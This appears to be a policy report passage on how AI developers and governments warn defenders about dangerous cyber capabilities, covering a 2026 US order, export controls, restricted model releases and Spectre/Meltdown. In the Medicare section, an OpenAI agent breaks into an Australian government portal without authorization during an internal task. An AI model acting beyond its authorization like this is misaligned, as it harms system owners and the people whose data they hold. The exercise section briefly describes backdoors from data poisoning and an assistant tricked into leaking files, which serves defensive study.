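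Accounts differ on when the 30-day window closes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* follows the order's wording, while journalists mostly write "30 days before release", which most readers will take to mean public release. If the finished framework uses "release" in that sense, the trusted partners' access might have to fit inside the same 30 days, and a partner could get only a week.

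### The clearinghouse

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, working with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and infrastructure operators. In July the administration announced that the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, was already operating. The Treasury houses it, and open-source software providers are taking part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

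Its job starts after someone has a model that can find flaws. It is supposed to coordinate scanning, so that five companies do not each spend a week finding the same bug. It is also supposed to check that reported flaws are real, decide which ones maintainers should fix first, and help distribute the patches. This is sensible help for maintainers who have more reports than they can handle. In the exposure formula, it shortens P, the time defenders need, but does not change lead time.

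The Gold Eagle clearinghouse depends on people sending it their findings, and according to GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, its success depends on industry's trust. As Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) pointed out, the announcement did not explain how a company joins, what rules govern sharing or how the clearinghouse will protect details of unpatched flaws. The last omission matters a good deal because a database of unpatched flaws in American infrastructure would be a very attractive target for attackers.

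Consumer Finance Monitor also expects that bank regulators may mention Gold Eagle in their guidance. An examiner might then ask a bank why it had not joined a voluntary scheme. By September, companies had several such schemes to choose from because states and private groups had started their own (*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026).

The order does not connect the clearinghouse to the access framework. If NSA testers learn during the 30 days that a model is very good at breaking into one manufacturer's insulin pumps, no provision requires them to tell the clearinghouse, the manufacturer or the hospitals. The NSA spies on foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so it will sometimes have a reason to keep a flaw secret. Some of its officials may pass on such findings anyway, but defenders cannot rely on that.

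### The export controls of June 12

The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days after the order. The controls covered the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026).

The controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, abroad and inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The suspension would have affected any defenders using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their own software.

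The government did not publish its directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that, according to Anthropic, the directive cited "national security authorities". Other developers cannot tell from that phrase what they should avoid. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that export law fit the case poorly. Under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as an export. But the answers a model might give to a future user do not exist yet, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, has said that merely potential access is not a release. The bureau could in principle have put the models themselves on its control list, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the Biden-era rule containing the entry that would have covered model weights.

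The controls lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew them on June 30 after the bureau evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means goods reaching people who are not supposed to have them. The word "now" suggests that something had changed since June 12, perhaps the models' safeguards.

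Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 returned only to selected US organisations, with the government's approval, and Anthropic was to work with officials on extending access to its other partners, including those abroad. The government was therefore in effect helping to decide which defenders could use Mythos 5.

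According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic also promised to give government testers more access before future releases and to share more information with them. The promise may have been a sensible lesson from a bad month, a concession it made to get the models back, or both. Anthropic had been letting the government test its models since 2024, so the promise extended an existing practice.

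### The GPT-5.6 preview

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The request became public on June 25, while Anthropic's models were still offline. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

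OpenAI agreed. The next day it released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Accounts differ on who chose them. OpenAI said that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which sounds voluntary. Axios' source described the partners as government-approved. Gao (2026) writes in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that officials had to approve them one at a time.

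OpenAI described its own part as voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). But it objected to the process becoming a long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. This is a fair point, though OpenAI is an interested party. When a model is useful to both attackers and defenders, delaying its public launch also delays access for the thousands of defenders who are not among the chosen 20.

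On July 8 the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress. By then, the 20 or so partners had had the model for about 12 days. A partner that needed 60 days to fix its systems would have been exposed for 48 days instead of 60, a modest gain. Nothing in the episode shows how many partners used the time for defence.

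### The August framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework on schedule by August 1, and on August 4 the White House held a closed meeting to go through it with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The order had told officials to design the framework "with AI developers", but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting.

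The public knows the framework's contents only through people who were briefed on it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's own service. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own. If so, the framework also slows the developer's internal use of unreleased models, which earlier governance proposals often did not cover.

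Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Testing late gives better measurements, because a half-trained model may be weaker than the finished one and its safeguards may not be ready, but it reduces lead time. A developer whose staff see a capability emerge mid-training could give months of notice, while a review of the nearly finished model starts only weeks before launch.

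The framework has no single agency in charge of reviews. Gao names the National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary as joint leaders. A developer that finds something alarming could therefore contact CAISI, the NSA, CISA, Gold Eagle or any of at least three senior officials. The 2024 disclosure proposal called for a single point of contact for such cases.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the exemption the day after the meeting. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. This is probably the scheme's largest gap for defenders. A company can switch off a closed model if it turns out to be dangerous, as Anthropic did on June 12, but nobody can recall weights that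 thousands of people have copied, so early warning is most useful for open releases. A voluntary American framework could hardly bind Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers whose open models worry Washington, but it could have invited American developers of open models, some of whom are unsure whether they may take part.

The White House has not published the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it had no plan to do so in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, and there has been no sign of publication since Conner wrote in October. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it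 was unclassified.

### Licensing in all but name, or time without a statute

Critics object that a company cannot really refuse. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that the White House is running a system of soft compliance, in which a developer has no room to say no once officials decide that its model is a national security risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described a "de facto licensing regime" worked out in private. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House for its standards and for the basis of the controls on Anthropic.

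The opposing argument is that voluntary access is faster than legislation. In May 2026, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, took up a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier. Developers would show CAISI any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before launch. Officials could use those weeks to look for dangers and organise defences through the channels they already have. The plan would work under current law. Congress can take years to pass a statute, while only two months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April and the June order.

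The institute opposes licensing and warns that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress has a similar fear. It imagines officials choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and excluding the Democratic National Committee, with no way for outsiders to find out. The two groups disagree, however, about whether the United States already has a licensing system.

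Government testing of unreleased models appears to be voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to it in August 2024, almost two years before officials took any model off the market, and there is no known case of a company being penalised for declining. Critics who doubt that collaboration is voluntary have the stronger argument when it comes to launches, since OpenAI waited for the government's approval and Mythos 5 came back only to organisations that officials had approved. Courts would probably block a licensing requirement without a statute behind it, as Just Security argued about the order. But a court can act only if someone sues, and a company that has agreed to a request has little to sue over.

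No company has openly rejected the framework, so nobody knows what would happen if one did. If a company quietly refused and faced no consequences, that would be good evidence that the scheme is voluntary, but outsiders wouldn't know about it.

Twenty-eight organisations, from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the President on September 9 to publish the framework, in a letter released by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the framework's standards, structure and working details. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, said in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that outsiders cannot judge whether the benchmarks are any good.

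Secrecy also makes it harder for defenders to plan, a problem the public debate has mostly overlooked. A regional hospital group that wants to be a trusted partner does not know whether it qualifies, whom to ask or how much notice it would get, so it cannot write a response plan that depends on early access. Publishing the rules for choosing partners would not reveal what any model can do.

The signatories also argue that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench them. The Washington Examiner's *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* makes the same complaint from the right. Companies that were not briefed must decide whether to opt in to a framework they have not read. How much this hurts them is hard to say. Many have less advanced models that the framework would probably not cover, and developers of open models escape a review that could delay their competitors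 by a month. But some of them told Nolan that customers may come to prefer a closed model that appears to have the government's approval. That could happen even if the review had only found no reason to delay the model.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on September 29, committing to internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They are to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of the reported commitments concerns warning defenders outside the company.

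### Sharing with allied governments

Software made in one country is used in others, so a British hospital may need a warning as much as an American one. The order does not say whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. In August, Axios could not find out whether the framework allows it. The European Union declined to comment, and the British government did not answer. In October, Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

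The June controls show how a broad restriction could block testing by foreign governments. According to Anthropic, the controls covered all foreign nationals, so they applied to a tester at AISI as much as to a foreign spy. AISI evidently kept some access or regained it quickly, because it was testing Mythos 5 in July, when Anthropic had restored that model only to selected American organisations.

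If a developer with agreements in both countries gives a new model to AISI and CAISI on the same day, American officials may object that a covered model has gone abroad before their review is over. If it waits, Britain gets the model up to 30 days later, even though British hospitals and banks will face the same attackers on launch day. The two governments could settle this with an agreement that named AISI as a trusted partner or exempted it from the waiting period. They have not announced such an agreement, and even with one, smaller allies without a testing institute would still have to rely on whatever the two governments chose to tell them.

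## Three cases of selective, early and late warning

Agreements and executive orders set out who may test a model, but they reveal little about whom a company contacts when it finds something dangerous. Three cases are unusually well documented: the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws of 2017, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI's late report of a break-in at an Australian government portal that September. Only Anthropic was warning people about what a model could do, while Intel had a flaw to report and OpenAI an incident, but all three companies had to decide whom to tell and how soon.

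### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown are processor design flaws that let a malicious program read parts of a computer's memory it should not be able to see, which may contain passwords or another customer's data. Chipmakers could not repair processors they had already sold, so the companies that write operating systems and run cloud services had to change their software to work around the flaws.

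Researchers at Google and at several universities and companies found the flaws independently, according to SecurityWeek. Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017 and gave them 90 days to fix the flaws before it published them (MacRumors, 2018). The fixes took longer, and Google extended the deadline, eventually to January 9, 2018. Meanwhile, the chipmakers needed other companies' help with the patches, so those companies joined the embargo, a promise to keep the flaws secret until an agreed date.

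The embargo nearly held, but Linux developers work in public, and outside experts noticed them making hurried changes to how the system protects its memory. The news site The Register broke the story, and the companies brought their announcement forward to January 3. Although Intel had had about seven months to prepare, it did not tell US-CERT, the government team that issued national cybersecurity warnings, until that day, according to techpartner.news' *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public*.

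Three weeks later, the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the chief executives of Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to SecurityWeek, it asked who had proposed the embargo and why, when the companies had told US-CERT and CERT/CC, and how the secrecy had affected critical infrastructure. A security firm had accused CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, of leaking the firm's findings in 2003.

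Intel replied that hackers had not exploited the flaws, so it had seen no need to share them with the authorities. On that reasoning, a government would hear about a flaw only after an attack had begun, with no lead time left. Intel's better argument, according to SC Magazine's *Intel tells committee it followed industry standards with Spectre/Meltdown reveal*, was that it had followed the standard practice of protecting users by keeping a flaw quiet until a fix exists. US-CERT could not have patched a processor, and every extra person who knew about the flaws might have leaked them. A company may also hesitate to tell a government whose spies collect software flaws for their own use.

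Alphabet, the parent company of Google, which found the flaws, told the committee that, as usual, it had left the chipmakers to decide whether to inform governments. Intel decided not to tell US-CERT.

Intel had given a different explanation in January, when The Wall Street Journal reported that it had told some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the American government. An Intel representative said the company had intended to brief the government but the news had come out too early. If so, Intel had left the briefing until the last week of a seven-month embargo.

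The Gazette reported that current and former federal officials worried about the national security implications. A foreign government that learned of the flaws from a company under embargo could have spent months exploiting them, although there is no public evidence that any did. At a Senate hearing in July 2018, an Arm executive testified that Arm had also told customers in China. This made sense from an engineer's point of view, because Lenovo builds computers and Alibaba runs a large cloud service, so both had patches to prepare.

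The secrecy made the first days harder for people outside the embargo. Smaller cloud companies had to start work on the same day as the attackers. CERT/CC had to write public advice on the day the news broke, and its first notice listed the solution as replacing the processor, which most users could not do. It soon changed this to installing updates. Intel told Congress that it had not analysed the danger to critical infrastructure because it did not expect the flaws to affect industrial control systems. Within days of the news, makers of such systems published warnings about their own products. With even two weeks' notice, US-CERT could have asked them to check.

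The chairmen of the House and Senate commerce committees later raised the problem with CERT/CC. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, they were concerned about how companies coordinate such disclosures and about imprecise language that could give companies and users a false sense of security.

Intel had a government contact in US-CERT, which had existed since 2003 and which any large technology company knew how to reach. Intel's relationships with its customers worked fairly well, since the companies that had to write patches got the information they needed. But the list of whom to tell followed the supply chain, so it left out US-CERT, which protects computers but doesn't make or sell them.

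### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had already chosen the companies that would get Mythos Preview when it announced the model on April 7, 2026. Nolan (2026) reported on launch day that Anthropic was concerned the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic also expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon, and wanted defenders to start work before attackers had an equivalent model.

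Anthropic says its partners are responsible for infrastructure that billions of people depend on. Of the eleven launch partners, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft provide cloud services or operating systems. Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia make hardware, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. JPMorganChase is the only bank, and the Linux Foundation supports open-source projects. This is a sensible list for getting patches to as many people as possible, because a single fix from Apple or Microsoft reaches hundreds of millions of devices. But all eleven are American, and none is a hospital, a power company or a water utility.

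Amazon and Google are also major investors in Anthropic and sell access to its models. Existing business relationships may therefore have influenced who got the first warning, as they did at Intel. It is hard to tell how much, because almost anyone would consider both companies important defenders.

#### What governments heard

The news aggregator Particle News reports that Anthropic briefed US agencies on the model. At the time, the company was contesting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, so the two sides could evidently discuss security during a legal fight. Anthropic's testing agreement with the Commerce Department, in place since 2024, probably helped, because it gave the company contacts who were not involved in the dispute.

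In the week of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large American banks to discuss the model, so even banks that were not Glasswing partners could learn that they should prepare. But Axios reported later in April that CISA had no access to Mythos Preview, although the NSA was using it. This was an unfortunate gap because CISA's job includes helping hospitals and utilities, which were not among the launch partners.

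#### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By launch day, the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Maintainers had patched under 1% of the flaws by then, but that share is a poor measure of their speed because Anthropic's reviewers were still checking many of the findings and had not yet reported them.

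Mozilla, which makes Firefox, did much better. It reported later in April that Firefox 150 alone fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla had worked with Anthropic earlier in the year, when Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser, so its staff had some practice handling Anthropic's reports. This is the best sign in the Mythos case that an existing relationship helped. But Mozilla also has a paid security team, and might have coped nearly as well with reports from someone it had never worked with.

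Many open-source maintainers have no such team. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who was spending hours a day on security reports written with AI. Many were good, so he could not ignore them. Since few people had access to Mythos Preview then, most of the reports must have come from models already public.

Suppose a volunteer who can fix two flaws a week receives 40 valid reports on the same day. Fixing them all would take 20 weeks, or 140 days, slightly longer than Anthropic's maximum of 135 days before it publishes. A second volunteer would cut this to 70 days, but an earlier warning would help only if the first volunteer started earlier.

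Anthropic offered much more help with finding vulnerabilities than with fixing them. Besides the $100 million in usage credits, it committed $4 million to open-source security groups, according to Particle News. That 25 to 1 ratio slightly overstates the difference, because partners can also use the credits to write patches, and a credit costs Anthropic less than its face value. Still, a maintainer with 40 unread reports would probably prefer another person's help to more credits.

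#### How long the head start lasted

The launch partners' lead over the public was fairly short. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its next model, by June 12, when export controls briefly made it unavailable. That was 66 days after the Glasswing announcement, less than the 90 days a maintainer normally gets to fix one flaw. Fable 5's safeguards should have made it harder for attackers to use than Mythos Preview was for the partners, so 66 days is a lower bound on the useful lead time. That bound is not very reassuring, because testers have often found ways around such safeguards.

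In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join the nearly 50 it had started with, as Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports. The newcomers had less than two weeks before the public could use Fable 5. For them, the invitation was mainly a chance to use a strong model with fewer restrictions.

Organisations that Anthropic did not choose have an obvious reason to complain. A bank that competes with JPMorganChase, or a security firm that competes with CrowdStrike, faces the same attackers with less time to prepare, while its rival gets early experience with a valuable product. The excluded organisations did get some warning from the announcement. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, the first time it had done so for a model it was not selling. A security manager could read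 it and immediately start arguing for faster patching. Willison, who was also not a partner, thought the restriction was a reasonable trade-off for giving trusted teams extra time, and wanted OpenAI to take part too.

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and lets defenders apply instead of waiting for an invitation. Once they verify their identity, OpenAI relaxes some of the safeguards that would otherwise stop its models from helping with security work. In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered some of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer security-related requests.

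The only security engineer at a small hospital could plausibly get into OpenAI's programme, and would have had little chance of becoming a Glasswing launch partner. But the underlying model was already public, so the engineer would gain a more helpful tool but not much lead time. Identity checks also reveal little about what people will do with the model. Developers could easily combine the two approaches by giving a model to a few large software makers first, then to verified applicants, and to everyone else some weeks later.

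### The Australian Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time (June 18 in the United States, the date most accounts give), an OpenAI agent working on an internal research task broke into a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not learn of the break-in until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

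OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's public address for reporting security problems. OpenAI described the vulnerability and offered to brief the agency's security staff.

Agency staff did not notice the email until 2:12 p.m. on Friday, September 11, during their daily check of the inbox. They began testing the reported vulnerability after the weekend and confirmed it on September 15. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day, according to Guardian reporting relayed by the Bot Mutiny blog post *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the problem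 until nine days after OpenAI's email. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two days later.

Between the break-in and that first contact, 96 days passed:

| Period in 2026 | Days | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 to August 12 | 55 | OpenAI had the records but had not yet documented the breach |
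| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI knew, Services Australia did not |
| September 10 to September 22 | 12 | Services Australia had the email but had not asked OpenAI for details |

The 29-day delay is the hardest to excuse, because the hole in the portal was open to anyone else who found it, and a two-line message in August would have let Services Australia close it. A company may reasonably want to check its facts before it reports something so embarrassing, and OpenAI explained that it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. But the email it eventually sent had only five paragraphs, and OpenAI accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

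After speaking to Sam Altman, Prime Minister Albanese told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said that officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on September 22. OpenAI had offered a briefing twelve days earlier, so the government shares the blame for that part of the delay.

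The choice of inbox probably mattered more than the 36 hours it took someone to open the email. OpenAI described a vulnerability and sent the message to the address where outsiders report them, so cybersecurity staff followed their normal process and checked whether the flaw was real. That would have been a good response to an ordinary bug report. But it took longer for anyone to treat the email as news that an American company's AI agent had broken into a government system, which ministers would want to know.

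The government's own inquiry came to a similar conclusion. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), found OpenAI's timing and method inadequate but called the company's conduct since then constructive. It also found that officials did not consider the incident's wider implications early enough, because the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks and officials were unsure whether this incident was something new.

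OpenAI later admitted that it should have notified and worked with the government sooner, Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. Shortly before the notification, it had said that the industry did not yet have a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning unintended behaviour by an AI system, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The lack of a standard is a real problem for reporting strange behaviour that harms nobody outside the company, but it is a weaker excuse for being late to report a vulnerability in someone else's server, because security researchers have been reporting vulnerabilities to server owners for decades.

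#### The contacts OpenAI already had

OpenAI already had contacts in the Australian government. On August 22, 2025, an OpenAI employee emailed a contact at the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) to say in confidence that the company would announce an Australian office four days later. The official thanked the employee for the "early heads up", according to emails released by DISR (2026). The Department of Finance prepared a briefing for Gallagher on a meeting that OpenAI had requested about AI projects and investment. The attendees included OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. In December 2025 the company launched a national programme, which OpenAI (2025) described as a way to support AI infrastructure and train Australians.

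OpenAI gave a named official four days' notice of good news, but sent bad news to a public inbox 84 days after the event. The security team that had the information lacked the policy staff's relationships with officials. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Guardian's reporting, Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September and later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. Altman may not have known about it, which would suggest that the news had not been shared widely inside OpenAI.

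#### What changed afterwards

Services Australia's portal closed, and the government moved the data to more secure systems. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and promised to work with Australia on how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. It also committed money for cyber defence and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

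Kwon apologised to members of parliament at a hearing in October (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). At the same hearing, OpenAI admitted that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). The government's review recommended working with OpenAI's task force and exploring secondments, in which officials would spend time at AI companies and company staff would spend time in government. An official who had spent six months at OpenAI would at least know whom to contact there. In November, the government went beyond voluntary cooperation and announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a duty to report hacks (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026).

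### Contacts, motives and chance

Judging by the dates in the Medicare case, better contacts between OpenAI and Services Australia would probably have helped only a little. A direct line between the two security teams might have saved most of the last 12 days, but it would not have made OpenAI notice the breach any sooner. It would have shortened the 29 days only if OpenAI's staff had felt able to phone someone they knew with half-finished findings. That is plausible, since people often tell a trusted colleague things they would not yet put in a formal letter, but the published emails cannot confirm it.

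Intel's case supports the same conclusion. The company knew how to contact US-CERT and decided not to, so it needed a reason to call, or a rule requiring someone to. Regular meetings might have given it a reason. If US-CERT's staff had explained in 2016 that they could quietly ask makers of industrial equipment to check their products, Intel might have seen them as useful in 2017. It might equally have worried about leaks and kept quiet.

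Motives could explain the differences between the companies about as well as contacts do. Anthropic's warning also advertised an impressive model to companies that buy such models. Intel and OpenAI had to admit that something had gone wrong with their own products. This fits Gal-Or and Ghose's economic model, in which firms share more when sharing attracts customers and less when it exposes their failings. Anthropic's managers may well have been sincerely worried, but the warning did not conflict with their commercial interests.

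Three cases can't separate these explanations, because the cases differ in too many other ways. Anthropic had discovered a capability before release and could choose when to announce it. Intel had to keep to an embargo that involved competitors, and OpenAI was reporting something that had already happened. Even if companies with good contacts warn people earlier, the contacts may not be the cause, since a company that takes security seriously is likely both to build contacts and to warn people early.

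The cases are also an odd sample. Angry legislators demanded letters and emails from Intel and the Australian government, and Anthropic publicised Glasswing itself. If a developer privately warned a pump manufacturer last year and the manufacturer quietly fixed its pumps, no legislature would have held a hearing about it. Successful private warnings may therefore be much more common than the public record suggests, or they may be very rare.

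It is also unclear how much harm the timing did or prevented. Intel knew of no attacks that had used Spectre or Meltdown before the announcement, and Marles described the Medicare information as "not particularly sensitive". With Mythos, if a bank gets through the summer without a breach, Glasswing's patches may have worked, or nobody capable may have tried to break in. Firefox's 271 repairs are more solid evidence because they removed real flaws, but nobody knows how many of those flaws attackers would have found.

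Developers could make future cases easier to learn from by recording when they discovered a problem, when they told each defender, and when the defender confirmed and fixed it. With a few dozen such records, a researcher could compare how quickly similar warnings reached defenders who already met regularly with the developer and those who did not.

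## What simulations of AI crises have found

Real warnings are rare and often private, so governments, think tanks and AI companies also practise on invented ones. Most of these simulations have been tabletop exercises, which let a dozen officials work through a national emergency in an afternoon. But the people who write the scenario largely decide what the players discuss.

### How planners build a tabletop exercise

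Planners usually decide what they want to learn before they write the scenario. In its AI exercises, CISA wanted to learn what information companies and agencies could share after a cyber incident involving an AI system, and how companies respond when such an incident develops in stages. It also wanted to find weak points in participants' response plans and learn what each side needed from the others.

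The next step is to prepare the documents. CISA's *CTEP Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) explains how to adapt the main ones, including the objectives, scenario, discussion questions, agenda and situation manual (the booklet players follow).

CISA published the scenario from its first AI exercise. According to *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, a notice from the American water industry's ISAC (WaterISAC), the scenario has three modules, or chapters of the story. Each contains injects (new information that the facilitator gives the players), followed by discussion questions and the outcomes that the planners hope the discussion will reach.

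Suppose planners want to know whether a developer would warn hospitals about an unreleased model in time. In the first module, the developer's testers find that the model can break into a common make of infusion pump. The facilitator asks the developer's staff whom they would call that day and the hospital's staff what they would do after the call. The second module is set three days later, when participants learn that a thief may have copied the model. In the third, pumps start to fail in two cities the day before the planned launch.

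The order of the injects matters. If the planners mentioned the theft in the first module, the developer's staff would probably call everyone at once, and nobody would find out whether they would have called without knowing about it.

A desired outcome for the first module might be that the developer names a contact at the pump manufacturer and the hospital names the person who can take pumps off its network. Writing the outcome down gives observers something to compare the discussion with. It can also tempt a facilitator to steer players towards the expected answer when letting them get stuck would be more useful.

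Planners also have to decide what to hide from players. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, prepared a crisis exercise for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The facilitators' briefing, ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), is marked "Do not distribute to the players". It describes an attacker who poisons an AI model's training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave later. The fictional victims include an airport and a financial firm. Players who had read the briefing would have known where to look, but real security staff might spend days wondering whether the model was just making mistakes.

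After the last module, the facilitator leads a debrief while participants still remember what confused them. The organisers then write the after-action report. In the pump example, the report's most useful finding might be that the developer and the hospital each expected the manufacturer to warn the other hospitals.

### CISA's exercises of 2024

In June 2024, CISA held what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents, at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts attended from companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Scale AI, and agencies including the FBI, the NSA and the Departments of Defense and Justice.

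The exercise lasted four hours. If 50 people had shared that time equally, each would have spoken for less than five minutes, even if the opening and closing remarks had taken no time. That is enough to meet people and hear roughly how their organisations work, but not enough to go through anyone's response plan in detail.

The players dealt with a cybersecurity incident that Palo Alto Networks, one of the participating companies, described as simulating the compromise of a critical AI system. They were therefore practising for an attack on AI, which is a different problem from warning others about what a new model can do. A company under attack already knows it has a problem and wants help, but a developer that warns a hospital about a dangerous capability has to persuade it to spend money on a problem that isn't visible yet.

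CISA held the second exercise later that year, hosted by Scale AI. It brought in infrastructure companies that were adding AI to their operations. This was a useful change because those companies would have to act on many warnings. About 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries took part across the two exercises, so the second probably drew more new participants than the first had in total.

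CISA used the second exercise to test a draft playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. It published the final version in January 2025.

### The playbook and its use

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* guides members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the agency's partnership with industry, on voluntarily sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. It also explains what CISA may do with the information. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), the playbook identifies kinds of information that would be useful to infrastructure operators more broadly.

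For example, attackers might trick a company's AI assistant into revealing customers' files. The company could tell CISA how the trick worked and which software it affected, and CISA could alert other users of that software. The company would know in advance roughly what CISA might do, but CISA does not promise to do it. That is reasonable, since CISA cannot predict what it will receive, but it gives a hesitant lawyer little to point to as a benefit of sharing.

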